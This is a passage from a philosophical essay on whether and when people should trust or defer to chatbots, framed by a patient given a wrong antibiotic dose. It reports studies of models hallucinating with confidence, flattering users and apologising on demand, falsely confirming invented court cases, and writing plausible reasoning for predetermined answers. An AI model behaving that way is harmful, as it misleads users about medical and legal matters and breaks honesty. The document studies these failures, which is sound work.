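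Sparrow and Flenady would say that she now answers for the conclusion. They also accept that a person of recognised good judgement may vouch for a machine after watching it perform reliably, without a full explanation of how it works. So they ask for much the same evidence as a reductionist does, plus a person who will answer for the result.

*LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), an essay by TsviBT on the forum LessWrong, makes a related complaint about people who publish a model's text as if someone had written it. The essay contrasts a model's sentence, which it describes as "said by no one, to no one, for no reason", with a person's assertion. It argues that a person who asserts something should stake some reputation on it, so that others can track how reliable they are, ask follow-up questions and trace the claim to its root.

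Suppose the neighbour asks the chatbot about the antibiotic and posts "two tablets" in a family group chat under his own name. His relatives can hold him responsible for the claim, so this time somebody has vouched for it. But they will wrongly assume that he had some basis for it other than the chatbot's answer.

*LLM-generated text is not testimony* drew a good deal of criticism. One commenter replied that for most kinds of communication, what matters is how well the text fits the world. Another compared two posts, one giving a 2,000-digit number that anyone can easily verify as a counterexample to a famous mathematical conjecture, and the other a collection of Vietnam veterans' first-person stories. If a model had written both, the number would keep its value but the stories would be worthless. The dose is more like the number when the patient can check it against a leaflet. A third commenter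 pointed out that the text isn't the poster's own testimony even if models turn out to have minds. That seems right, and it means the neighbour's fault doesn't depend on whether chatbots have minds.

### Inventing a concept or borrowing one

Freiman proposes a new category, "AI-testimony". A person gains knowledge this way if a chatbot's output states a true claim or lets her infer one, if an AI generated and delivered the output with no other person directly involved, and if she experiences it much as she would a human's testimony. A recorded station announcement doesn't qualify, and neither does a phone reading out a text message from someone's brother, since the brother is the one testifying.

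By this definition, the wrong dose gave the patient no knowledge because it was false, but the corrected dose could. The definition doesn't require reliability, though, so a chatbot that guessed "one tablet" would also satisfy it. The definition therefore can't explain what she was entitled to assume. Freiman assigns blame to the people and institutions behind the product and leaves how they should share it to later work.

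In *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) doubts that new definitions help much and thinks they can go wrong. In Bell's example, a student uses language models to generate several essays on the Soviet collapse, picks one and hands it in as her own. Her professor spots the fraud but still learns something about Soviet media. Freiman's definition might exclude the essay because a person selected it.

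Bell would keep the concept of testimony unchanged and reason about an AI system as if it were a human testifier, much as scientists learn about one system by studying a similar one. The comparison is good for a given question if the features that determine the answer for humans have counterparts in the AI, and no known difference between the two undermines it.

To judge the dose, the patient might imagine that a pharmacist had texted it to her. She would want to know how often the pharmacist had been right, whether other pharmacists agreed, and whether the pharmacist had an interest in a particular answer. Bell applies all three tests to AI. Track record is easy to apply. Agreement needs more caution than Bell gives it, because models share so many errors that a second chatbot's answer of "two tablets" could add much less evidence than a second pharmacist's.

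The apology carries over poorly from the pharmacist to the chatbot. An embarrassed pharmacist would probably double-check the next dose, but Bell lists sincerity and being a fitting target of resentment among the human traits that AI systems lack. On Bell's approach, the user can therefore reason from the record but shouldn't rely on the apology. Bell also thinks the approach avoids anthropomorphism, since treating a chatbot as a pharmacist for one purpose doesn't mean crediting it with a pharmacist's mind.

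### Trust or only reliance

Annette Baier introduced the idea that trust, unlike reliance, can be betrayed. Karen Jones developed it and concluded that trust isn't an attitude people can take towards machinery. Philosophers who accept this often say that someone who trusts a bridge is really trusting the people who built and maintain it. This explanation works less well for the chatbot, because the patient might trust the company to have tested its product, but that isn't the same as trusting it about her tablets.

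On Baier's account, then, the patient can only rely on the chatbot. There may be room for something between reliance and trust. Williams and Bayne mention Freiman and Boaz Miller's suggestion that people can have "quasi-trust" in a machine, which rests on expectations about what it ought to do as well as predictions of what it will do. If the patient thinks "it should have told me to check the leaflet", she has such an expectation.

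Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that it is a mistake even to speak of misplaced trust in language models, because doing so assumes a source that could deserve trust, and they say models have no mechanism for holding or revising beliefs. Evidence of belief-like states in models makes that claim about beliefs less secure than they suggest. People can also misjudge the credibility of a source that has no beliefs, as when they trust a thermometer more than its accuracy warrants.

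*Credible LLMs* (Löschke 2025) proposes a standard for advice that doesn't depend on goodwill, which AI systems lack. Developers often aim for "trustworthy AI", meaning AI that fits ethical values in general, but not every such value bears on a particular expert system. Löschke wants models to be credible as well, meaning knowledgeable in their field and truthful. Credibility here is a quality of the source, not how much a hearer believes it. On this account, a truthful model wouldn't nudge users towards a course of action, tell them what they want to hear, or pretend to have expertise it lacks.

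If the chatbot had no good basis for "two tablets", it broke the rule against pretended expertise by answering without a caveat. Its apology may have broken the rule against pleasing the user. The patient could test this by "correcting" a right answer with a wrong one. If the chatbot apologises just as readily, its apology is no evidence about the dose.

### Where an excess could come from

*The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) argues that in ordinary conversation people treat chatbots as informants by default, although researchers and others with a deliberate policy may treat the outputs as data to check. It attributes this partly to design, because chatbots converse, use the first person, and correct and retract what they have written, which invites people to respond as they would to a speaker. The support is modest, since the paper relies partly on asking readers to examine their own experience.

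If the argument is right, credibility excess arises because the patient learned how far to believe advisers by dealing with people. She extends the same default trust to a chatbot that hasn't been shown to deserve it. Anti-reductionism explains this most easily, because it holds that default trust is legitimate between people, so her only mistake is applying it to a chatbot. On the assurance view, she may also be mistaken in thinking that someone has given her their word. The apology would reinforce this second mistake by making the chatbot look like a speaker who takes responsibility. A reductionist can say only that she generalised badly from human advisers to chatbots.

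A default level of trust borrowed from human testimony can also produce a credibility deficit. If someone believes a chatbot about medicines as much as she would a helpful stranger, she will underrate a chatbot that is more reliable than the strangers she is used to.

Whether an answer is reliable doesn't depend on whether philosophers call it testimony. Elizabeth Fricker (not Miranda Fricker) calls automated station announcements "fake testimony", yet Freiman reports that she thinks a listener who discovers that no one is speaking can keep her grounds for believing them. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds 2026) explains that what matters is how an answer is produced and checked. The sentence "the sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" has strong support when it comes from a calibrated test whose logs and standards can expose an error, but weak support when a model writes it because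 such numbers are typical in that kind of text. Through training, a model can benefit from corrections people made in the past, but correcting a new error requires a current check, such as a search, a sensor or a reviewer.

In the tablet case, the error could be caught only by the patient checking her leaflet. Access to a drug database might stop the chatbot from suggesting two tablets again, but it wouldn't make the chatbot more responsible for its words. If the company could somehow give it interests and a capacity for remorse instead, the patient would have someone to blame, but the dose could still be wrong.

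## When deferring to a language model is warranted

The patient who took two tablets found the mistake because her leaflet gave the right dose. For many questions she has no such source, and can check a chatbot's answer only against her own judgement. If the chatbot is right more often than she is, perhaps she should put that judgement aside. Philosophers were debating this well before chatbots existed, mostly about doctors, churches and governments.

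### Whether a chatbot can be an authority

An epistemic authority is a source that is much better placed than someone else to find the truth about a subject. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) uses the philosopher Christoph Jäger's definition, which also requires that the authority be able and prepared to help that person, and that the person correctly believe this. Authority in this sense is relative to the person, so a chatbot could be an authority on antibiotics for a patient but not for her pharmacist.

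Rico Hauswald argues that AI systems can be authorities, although the usual definitions require an authority to have beliefs and pass them on by testimony. In Bell's account, Hauswald points out that people already defer to things that have no beliefs or don't testify. He concludes that an authority is anything that indicates what is true strongly enough that a person ought to believe it. Bell objects that this definition reduces authority to reliability, because it would make a tree's rings an authority on the tree's age.

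In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, Zagzebski (2014) is willing to call a GPS system authoritative, though she thinks authority in its most interesting sense holds between persons. By contrast, *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) denies that AI systems can have genuine expertise, however accurate their predictions are.

The patient doesn't have to settle whether a language model counts as an authority. Tree rings are a better guide to a tree's age than her guess, so she should go by the rings whether or not they count as an authority. Her problem is what to do with her own opinion once she has a better source.

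### Replacing one's own reasons

The most demanding view of deference is preemption, which holds that an authority's verdict should replace one's own reasons on the question. Joseph Raz developed the idea for political authority, and Zagzebski extended it to belief. A person who defers in this way still has her own reasons but doesn't weigh them. In *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, Lackey (2018) repeats Zagzebski's example of a driver at a red light who knows that she is late and that a ticket would be expensive. If she treats the law as an authority, she stops without weighing these facts.

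In *Epistemic Authority*, a review of Zagzebski's 2012 book of the same name, Baril explains that if an authority had believed something else, the follower would have had reason to believe that instead. For Zagzebski, this deference is justified by the follower's own conscientious judgement that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing the authority than by working things out herself.

The main argument for preemption is that a person can match the track record of a more reliable authority only by following it every time. Raz imagines someone who first makes up his own mind and then gives the authority's view some extra weight where they disagree. Sometimes the extra weight won't be enough to change his answer, and in those cases he will be wrong more often than the authority.

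Suppose a chatbot answers 90% of yes-or-no questions about medicines correctly, a patient answers 70% correctly, and their mistakes are independent. Out of 100 questions, they disagree on 34, and the chatbot is right on 27 of these and the patient on 7. If she always follows the chatbot, she gets 90 answers right. If she overrules it in half of the disagreements, choosing them no better than at random, she gets 80. Raz says that a man who overrules his authority makes mistakes at his usual rate, but the patient in this example makes them more often than usual when she disagrees with the chatbot. She is right 21% of the time in those cases, compared with 70% overall.

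Zagzebski also cites experiments in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and the subject has to predict the next colour. Rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People tend to predict green on about 75% of the trials, which would make them right only 62.5% of the time.

Another reason to stop deliberating is that the deliberation itself may be faulty. Lackey, who rejects preemption, gives the example of a man who is bad at recognising sexism and knows that a colleague is good at it. If he weighs her verdict against his own impressions, he relies on the same poor judgement that produced those impressions.

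### Weighing the authority's verdict

The rival position is the total evidence view, on which an authority's verdict is one strong reason to weigh with the others. Jäger, Lackey, Katherine Dormandy and Trent Dougherty have defended versions of it. Lackey compares experts to expert witnesses at a trial, who advise the jurors but don't tell them what to conclude. In *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* (2016), she concludes that people should never believe preemptively.

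Lackey's best objection to preemption concerns absurd instructions. Zagzebski considers a doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for life, and says the patient can then stop regarding the doctor as an authority. Lackey answers that the patient has to compare the instruction with what she already knows about pills to notice that it is absurd, and preemption rules out this weighing. People in a closed group may never notice that what they are taught is absurd. Someone who grew up among white supremacists may well still trust their teaching after her most conscientious reflection, and Zagzebski's view would then make it rational for her to accept it. Preemption also gives no guidance when two authorities contradict each other, since it doesn't allow weighing one verdict against the other.

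Lackey doesn't think the track-record argument shows that preemption is necessary. The patient would get the same 90 answers right if she kept all her own reasons but always let the chatbot's verdict outweigh them. She would do better still by following the chatbot except when she knows it is wrong.

Keren, in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, defends preemption by looking at how people criticise one another. If a friend tells the patient to take the pharmacist's word, he can't fault her for not weighing all the evidence herself. Similarly, parents who trust a babysitter see her trustworthiness as a reason not to put cameras around the house. This seems right about trust between people, but it gives much less support to preemption for chatbots, because someone who merely relies on a chatbot has no such reason not to check it.

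### Lange's four conditions

Lange applies this debate to AI. "AI preemptionism" is the view that a recognised AI authority's output should replace the user's own reasons. Lange grants that the view is attractive because some narrow systems are more accurate than experts, don't get tired and give repeatable results. But he argues that three familiar objections to preemption become stronger when the authority is an AI system.

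Deferring to an AI system raises three problems. The first is that authorities can miss things a layperson knows. Users may assume that an AI system has already taken their reasons into account, because its workings are opaque and its statistics are impressive. The second is Lackey's worry about closed groups, which applies to AI because algorithms can shape what people see without their noticing, and AI systems lack the hesitation and self-doubt that help people question a human authority. The third is that followers lose their own grounds for belief and get none in return. If a doctor drops her own reasoning in favour of a diagnosis from an image-reading system that gives no reasons, she has no reasoning left to build on.

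These objections apply unevenly to chatbots. The first depends on an assumption that users are likely to make, and it doesn't apply to those who don't make it. The other two apply more to an image reader than to a chatbot, which can express doubt and will give reasons whenever asked. But those reasons may have little to do with how the chatbot reached its answer. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan et al., 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and Google Research, cites several studies in which models wrote plausible reasoning to explain a predetermined answer.

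Lange proposes a total evidence view in which the user defers to an AI authority by default, but withholds or reconsiders that deference in any of four circumstances:

1. The question lies outside the area in which the system has a validated record. The patient might ask about a herbal supplement when testers have only tried the chatbot on pairs of common drugs.
2. There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors, such as a news report that the chatbot keeps getting children's doses wrong.
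3. A comparably reliable authority, human or AI, disagrees. Her pharmacist might do so.
4. The user has evidence that the system plausibly didn't consider. Perhaps she has kidney disease and forgot to mention it.

In the fourth case she can tell the chatbot about her kidneys and ask again, as Lange suggests, but this won't help if the chatbot changes its answer whenever someone objects.

Lange thinks this approach would help experts keep their skills, because they would have to stay alert for the four circumstances. It would also justify human oversight of AI on grounds of accuracy alone and explain why distrust of an unproven system is reasonable. He expects few current systems to qualify as authorities. Medical imaging systems come closest, if they have a narrow task and have undergone rigorous clinical validation. A general chatbot has trouble meeting the conditions, starting with the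 first, because its users ask it about anything and can rarely tell which areas anyone has tested.

This view is close to preemption, although Lange presents it as an alternative. When none of the four circumstances applies, the user defers, and her own reasons have no obvious role. In *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, Hexsel approaches the same position from preemption, defending a narrower version of the thesis on which people may rationally disagree with an authority only in a limited range of cases.

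### When the chatbot and the user disagree

The two views differ little, as the table shows for 100 yes-or-no questions. In the first column, the chatbot is right 90% of the time, as before. In the second, the questions come from an area where it is right only 55% of the time. In both columns, the patient is right 70% of the time, and the patient's mistakes are independent of the chatbot's.

| Outcome | Chatbot right 90% of the time | Chatbot right 55% of the time |
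|---|---|---|
| Both right | 63 | 38.5 |
| Only the chatbot right | 27 | 16.5 |
| Only the patient right | 7 | 31.5 |
| Both wrong | 3 | 13.5 |
| Chance that the chatbot is right when they disagree | 79% | 34% |

If the patient knows only the overall figures of 90% and 70%, she accepts the chatbot's answer whether she preempts or weighs it against her own. When they disagree, weighing gives the chatbot a 79% chance of being right, assuming their mistakes are independent. The outcome doesn't depend much on that assumption. If she and the chatbot never made a mistake on the same question, the chatbot would still be right in 75% of their disagreements, and any overlap in their mistakes raises the figure.

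Her confidence in the answer, however, would depend on whether she preempts or weighs. If she preempts, she is 90% confident whatever she thought beforehand. If she weighs, she is 79% confident when she and the chatbot disagree and 95% confident when they agree. Jäger, in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016), argues that preemption goes wrong particularly in cases of agreement, and these figures illustrate one way it can. The difference may affect what she does. If the drug is dangerous, she might ring the pharmacist when the chance of error is one in five but not when it is one in ten.

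The two views recommend different answers only if she knows something about the particular question. Suppose she realises that it falls in the chatbot's weak area, where the chatbot has a 34% chance of being right when they disagree. If she weighs the evidence, she should prefer her own answer. A defender of preemption can reply that the chatbot is no authority in an area where she is more reliable. That is true, but she can't apply either view correctly unless she recognises that the question belongs to that area. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether users can spot such cases.

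Users would have to be fairly good at spotting a chatbot's weak area to gain by overruling it there. Suppose that 100 out of every 1,000 questions fall in the weak area, and that the chatbot is right on about 55% of those and 94% of the rest, which keeps its average at 90%. A patient who always follows it gets 900 answers right. If she could spot every weak question and use her own judgement there, she would get 915. But each time she overrules the chatbot on one of its good questions, her chance of being right falls from 94% to 70%, a loss of 24 percentage points, while overruling it on a weak question gains her only 15. She comes out ahead only if more than about 61% of the questions on which she overrules it are weak ones. If she overrules it whenever an answer feels odd, she could easily do worse than if she never overruled it. Lackey's advice to follow an authority except when one knows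 it is wrong is sound, but people can feel sure that an authority is wrong without knowing that it is.

The patient can also refuse to choose between the two answers. Keren uses this option to object to the track-record argument, since a believer, unlike someone deciding whether to sell a share, can suspend judgement. Zagzebski replies that the authority can suspend judgement too, so a follower does best by believing what the authority believes and suspending judgement when it does. This works with a chatbot only if the chatbot reliably indicates when the evidence is inconclusive, but Marchal and colleagues report that models tend to be overconfident.

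Suspending judgement also gives her time to ask someone else. If the pharmacist is right 95% of the time, asking about a weak question raises her accuracy by 40 percentage points, and asking about the others loses her only time. She can therefore tolerate many more false alarms if she responds to them by checking rather than by trusting her own judgement.

### Choosing between sources one can't judge

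The patient's problem resembles one that Goldman (2001) described in *Experts*. A novice has to choose between two human experts who disagree, and she knows too little about the subject to judge them by her own opinions. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence she might use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and other appraisals of their expertise, their interests and biases, and their track records.

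Arguments are the hardest to use, because a novice often can't tell whether the premises are true or how well they support the conclusion. She may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other has no reply, and Goldman thinks this is some sign of greater expertise. He is more doubtful about quick and smooth replies, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses give them too. He also cites Scott Brewer's warning that demeanour is an especially poor guide where there is a lucrative market for it. Chatbots have such a market, and companies may train them on people's ratings. The patient could ask the chatbot to argue for the opposite answer. If the second case sounds just as good to her, the first gave her little reason to believe its conclusion.

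Lackey suggests that people can recognise good advisers by how clearly they explain things and how well they listen, even when nobody can tell who is right. This suggestion faces the same difficulty, because chatbots are fluent about almost everything.

Agreement among experts is weak evidence if they aren't independent. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he does, so their agreement adds no evidence beyond his own opinion. Agreement among chatbots has a similar weakness, because they share many of their errors.

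Credentials work for people partly because someone who passes an exam usually has a much wider competence than the exam tests. A qualified pharmacist, for example, can usually tell when a question is beyond her. A model's exam results don't support the same inference. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, discuss MetaMedQA, a test of whether models notice when none of the answer options is correct and when they don't know enough to answer. Models with high accuracy on standard medical tests didn't necessarily have this ability.

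A chatbot has no fees or career to protect, and Lange counts freedom from social and economic pressure among the attractions of AI authorities. But the company that makes it has interests, and could train it to flatter users or favour certain products. Someone would have to compare many answers to detect this, unless the company disclosed it.

Track record is the most promising of the five. Testers can put thousands of questions to a chatbot, far more than most doctors would agree to answer. The patient's own experience is a much weaker guide. If 5% of her questions fall in the chatbot's weak area and she checks 40 answers, only about two of them will come from that area. She could easily form a good opinion of the chatbot without learning where it fails.

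DuVall (2026) argues in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models* that Goldman's criteria for expertise are out of date for language models. DuVall holds that models can be credible experts in limited circumstances, but that users are not justified in trusting them immediately and automatically.

*Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) points to a tension between using evidence to identify an authority and then believing things on its authority. The patient can reduce the tension by weighing evidence about the chatbot, such as its track record and credentials, without weighing evidence about antibiotics. She can't assess the chatbot's arguments this way, because doing so requires her to think about antibiotics.

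### What the system has to provide

Users might recognise bad cases more easily if the system helped them. Marchal and colleagues set out three properties that would make an AI system a trustworthy source. They leave open whether such systems have beliefs, and judge the systems by what they do.

The first property is competence. Developers should show that a system meets an agreed standard in each specialised area before they deploy it widely. The system should keep up as facts change, and distinguish established fact from inference, opinion and speculation. The second is falsifiability, which means the system presents its claims in a form that people can prove wrong. It should be able to show what evidence it used, how it weighed conflicting sources, and when its conclusion would no longer hold. If the chatbot had written "these are safe together provided your kidneys work normally", the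 patient would have known that her case was different. The third is epistemically virtuous behaviour, such as truthfulness, honesty about the limits of its knowledge, and willingness to revise its claims.

Karnatak and colleagues ask more narrowly when a particular user has adequate grounds for relying on a particular output. They take accuracy for granted and add three conditions, all of which must hold.

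Karnatak and colleagues' first condition is humility, which requires the system to recognise its limits and signal them in a way users can act on. In the American court case *Mata v. Avianca*, two lawyers filed a document citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When one of them asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, it said they were. Karnatak and colleagues count this as two failures, because the system gave no warning at first and then confirmed the inventions. A test of first answers alone would have missed the false confirmation.

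Users can also misread how a system signals its limits. AVA-AI, a question-answering tool now built on World Bank reports, declined to answer 40–70% of questions when its collection held about 50 reports, and users concluded that it wasn't very capable. After the collection grew to more than 4,000 reports, the tool declined fewer than 10%, and users could take a refusal as a sign that the evidence was lacking.

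The second condition is access, meaning that users can inspect, question and contest an answer. Citations alone don't provide this. A study by Magesh and colleagues, cited by Karnatak and colleagues, found that three commercial legal research tools gave false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of queries. Some of these answers cited real sources that didn't support the claim. A lawyer can catch an invented case fairly easily, because a search won't find it, but has to read a real case closely to see that it doesn't support the point.

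The third condition is resistance to epistemic injustice, which requires the system to treat its users as people whose knowledge and needs count. In one part of its testing, IatroBench presented 22 clinical scenarios either as a patient's question or as a doctor's, with the same medical facts. Across five models, the "doctor" received more complete guidance. In the example that motivated the test, a psychiatrist got detailed instructions for safely reducing a dose, while a patient with the same problem got a general referral. This difference affects reliability as well as fairness, because testers who phrase their questions as doctors would may overstate how useful the chatbot is to a patient.

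The three conditions may not all be necessary for reliance to be warranted. A scanner that was right 99% of the time in careful clinical trials but explained nothing would do badly on access, yet a clinic that knew the trial results would seem to have good grounds for relying on it. Karnatak and colleagues say that the required level of each condition depends on the context, but to allow reliance on the scanner they would have to set the level for access close to zero. The conditions are easier to defend for chatbots, whose accuracy varies a lot from one question to the next, because meeting them helps a user notice when a chatbot's average accuracy doesn't apply to her question.

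### Who does the checking

Ordinary users can't verify most of this. The patient can't measure how well the chatbot signals its limits or find out whether it answers doctors more fully than it answers her. Even professionals may struggle, since, as Karnatak and colleagues note, they differ in their time, expertise and access to databases. A system that doesn't signal its limits leaves the checking to its users, some of whom can't do it.

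But she has never checked her pharmacist's training either. She relies on institutions that have. Marchal and colleagues point out that peer review, professional incentives and penalties for dishonesty all support the credibility of human experts, and they propose similar arrangements for AI. The public would help set limits on acceptable errors in fields such as medicine and law. Systems would carry verifiable credentials, which could state the developer and model version, and public logs would record significant updates and retracted outputs. With such a log, the patient whose chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85% after an unannounced update might have found out.

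These are mostly proposals, and the patient would still have to decide which institutions to believe. That is probably easier than judging each answer, because an institution can build a public record over many years that journalists and rivals can examine.

Institutions could do most of what Lange's first two conditions require by publishing the areas in which a system has passed its tests and the errors it keeps making. They can do much less about the other two, because a regulator doesn't know that the patient's pharmacist disagreed with the chatbot, or that the patient left her kidney disease out of her question. The patient can notice these things without knowing any pharmacology, though she may need a reminder that they matter. A well-designed chatbot could ask about her kidneys before it answers.

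## What makes a model's answer seem more reliable than it is

A patient who has no results from accuracy tests of her chatbot still notices how sure its answer sounds, how long and friendly it is, whether it agrees with her, and whom it cites. Features like these are often fair evidence of reliability when a person is talking.

The strength of a cue depends on how much more often it accompanies right answers than wrong ones. Suppose a pharmacist is right 85% of the time, and sounds certain in 90% of her right answers but only 30% of her wrong ones. Her certainty triples the odds that she is right, so a confident answer from her deserves a credibility of 94%. A chatbot that is also right 85% of the time might sound certain in 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. Its certainty barely raises the odds that it is right, so a confident answer from it deserves a credibility of only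 86%. A patient who interprets the chatbot's tone as she would the pharmacist's will give it a credibility excess of nearly 9 percentage points.

### Answers with the source hidden

Researchers can test how much the text alone affects how reliable an answer seems by hiding who wrote it. Shruthi Shekar and colleagues did this with medical advice in a study published in NEJM AI in 2025. They showed 300 people answers to medical questions. Doctors had written some of the answers on an online health platform. A language model had generated the rest, and physicians had sorted those into accurate and inaccurate.

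Participants couldn't reliably tell the doctors' answers from the model's. They rated the model's accurate answers as more valid, trustworthy and complete than the doctors' answers, which may be justified. But they also rated its inaccurate answers about as highly as the doctors'. The comparison probably favors the model somewhat, because a doctor typing on a website may explain herself less fully than she would in person. Even so, the inaccurate answers got these ratings without any help from a brand or the reputation of AI.

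### Confident wording and length

People who are unsure tend to hesitate, hedge or answer briefly, partly because being confidently wrong is embarrassing. A model can produce a long, confident answer whether or not it is right.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) provides the best measurements. In its two main experiments, 301 people each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which users don't normally see. For multiple-choice questions, this is the probability the model assigns to the option it picks. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true".

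To measure discrimination, they took a correct answer and an incorrect one at random and asked how often the correct one had the higher confidence. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. These are the scores when people read the models' ordinary explanations:

| Model and questions | Model's internal confidence | Participants' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
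| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' internal numbers separated good answers from bad ones fairly well, but hardly any of that information reached the reader. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did not do clearly better.

Steyvers and colleagues measured calibration by grouping estimates into bands and comparing the average estimate in each band with the share of answers that were right. With GPT-3.5, participants were off by about 29 percentage points on average, and on the multiple-choice questions most of the error was overconfidence. The model's internal confidence had a much smaller error. However, the researchers chose questions evenly from across the range of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Participants who expected the models' usual performance would have looked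 overconfident for that reason alone, so the 29 points may overstate the excess in everyday use. The choice of questions is less likely to explain the discrimination scores, because they don't depend on the average level of anyone's estimates.

A second experiment compared three kinds of GPT-3.5 response: answers with long explanations (a median of 115 words), answers with short explanations (34 words), and bare statements of the answer and the model's confidence in it (about nine words). People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in bare statements, and most confident in answers with long explanations. But longer explanations did not make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones (0.54 for long explanations against 0.57 for bare statements). Length therefore has good experimental support as a source of credibility excess.

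Wording also affected people's confidence. Explanations that began with "I am not sure" lowered it, so readers do take hedges seriously. But the amount of hedging in the models' ordinary explanations didn't match their internal confidence. Steyvers and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. One is that developers train models on people's preferences, and people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations. The other is that once a model has written an answer, the most likely text to follow may be text that supports it.

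### An exact answer instead of "I don't know"

People who don't know a colleague's birthday rarely name a day, so an exact date, dose or title suggests that the speaker has looked it up or remembers it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered "03-07" (3 July or 7 March), 15 June and 1 January. None was right, as his birthday is in autumn.

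Their explanation begins with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Imagine giving the model a pile of statements, half of them valid and half of them random errors, and using the probabilities it assigns to sort them. Kalai and colleagues prove that, roughly,

(rate of errors in generated text) ≥ 2 × (rate of sorting mistakes)

Spelling follows patterns, so a good model can usually tell correct spellings from incorrect ones and rarely misspells anything. Birthdays don't follow a pattern, so if a person's birthday never appeared in the training text, the model can't tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones. It does little better than chance at judging whether a given date is correct, and a date it generates will almost always be wrong. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" shows, in a simplified setting, that the share of false answers should be at least the share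 of facts that appear exactly once in training. If 20% of birthdays appear once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every sentence it learned from was true.

Later training could teach the model to decline such questions, but developers choose between models partly by benchmark scores. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores better on average than declining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit. Human raters can push in the same direction because, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), they often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones.

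OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a company post about the same research, compares two of its models on a test of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong and declined to answer 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and declined 52%. The older model had slightly higher accuracy but gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. On questions like these, an answer from o4-mini deserves about 24% credibility and one from the newer model about 46%, even though the two answers could look identical on the screen.

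Telling a model the penalty for a wrong answer doesn't entirely stop it from answering when it should decline. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested models with the scoring rule stated alongside each question. If a wrong answer loses three points and a right one earns one, answering improves the expected score only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all scored below zero at that penalty, so each would have done better by declining every question.

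Newer models have improved a good deal, though unevenly. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark that subtracts wrong answers from right ones, with scores from −100 to 100. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of the first 40 models scored above zero, and that Gemini 3 Pro led with 13. In late 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first with 67, on a version without the questions that had become too easy.

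That model answered 79% of the questions correctly, which implies that it got about 12% wrong and declined or only partly answered the other 9%. So when it didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one more than half the time. Gemini 4 Argon did so only 4% of the time, which makes the fact that it answered at all much better evidence that it has some basis for its answer. A model can have a low rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had a rate of 8%, which it could achieve by declining nearly every question it would have got wrong.

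These tests show that, with many models, an exact answer is weaker evidence than it would be from a person. Exactness plausibly also makes people believe an answer more, but the tests did not measure that because they questioned only models, not readers.

### A friendly manner

A human adviser who responds to the details of a question has probably understood it, and one who is warm may be less likely to mislead. But developers can make a chatbot warm by adding a line to its instructions.

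In Liao and Sundar's *Chat but Verify* experiment, which used a false claim about ginger and chemotherapy, people found a more conversational assistant more credible. Liao and Sundar expected people to start with a "negative machine heuristic", an assumption that machines lack human intuition and judgement. McVerry reports that a conversational manner weakened that assumption. Sundar adds that a reply specific to the user's question seems made for them.

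Liao and Sundar also tested ways for users to check the answers. Some participants saw a small icon warning of possible errors, some had to click a verification button before going on, some could choose to click one, and some got neither. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, and nearly half of those who had the choice did so. People who choose to check may be warier to begin with, so the button may not explain all of the difference between them and the others.

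Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, varied the warmth of a chatbot's answers while keeping their content the same. They asked 199 people six multiple-choice questions and showed them the chatbot's answer to each one. Three of the answers were correct and three were wrong. For half the participants, a model had rewritten the answers in a warm style, with "Amazing question!" at the start, emojis, and an offer to explore the topic further.

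Yazan and colleagues found that a warmer chatbot roughly doubled the odds that a participant would agree with a wrong answer. They treat this as a route to overreliance, but their evidence is suggestive at best. The estimated effect on agreement with correct answers was almost as large and only just missed statistical significance, so warmth may make people more likely to agree with any answer. Warmth also did not clearly reduce participants' accuracy on the questions that the chatbot got wrong. The neutral chatbot already seemed fairly warm, scoring 4.8 out of 7 for perceived warmth against 5.7 for the warm one, so a comparison with a colder chatbot might have shown a bigger difference.

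Warmth had no detectable effect on whether people checked the answers elsewhere. Checking seemed to be a habit, since 82 participants opened ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 opened them for none. Those who trusted chatbots more in general were less likely to check.

### Agreement and flattery

Agreement is good evidence only when it is independent, so a friend who agrees with everything a patient says gives her no reason to be more confident.

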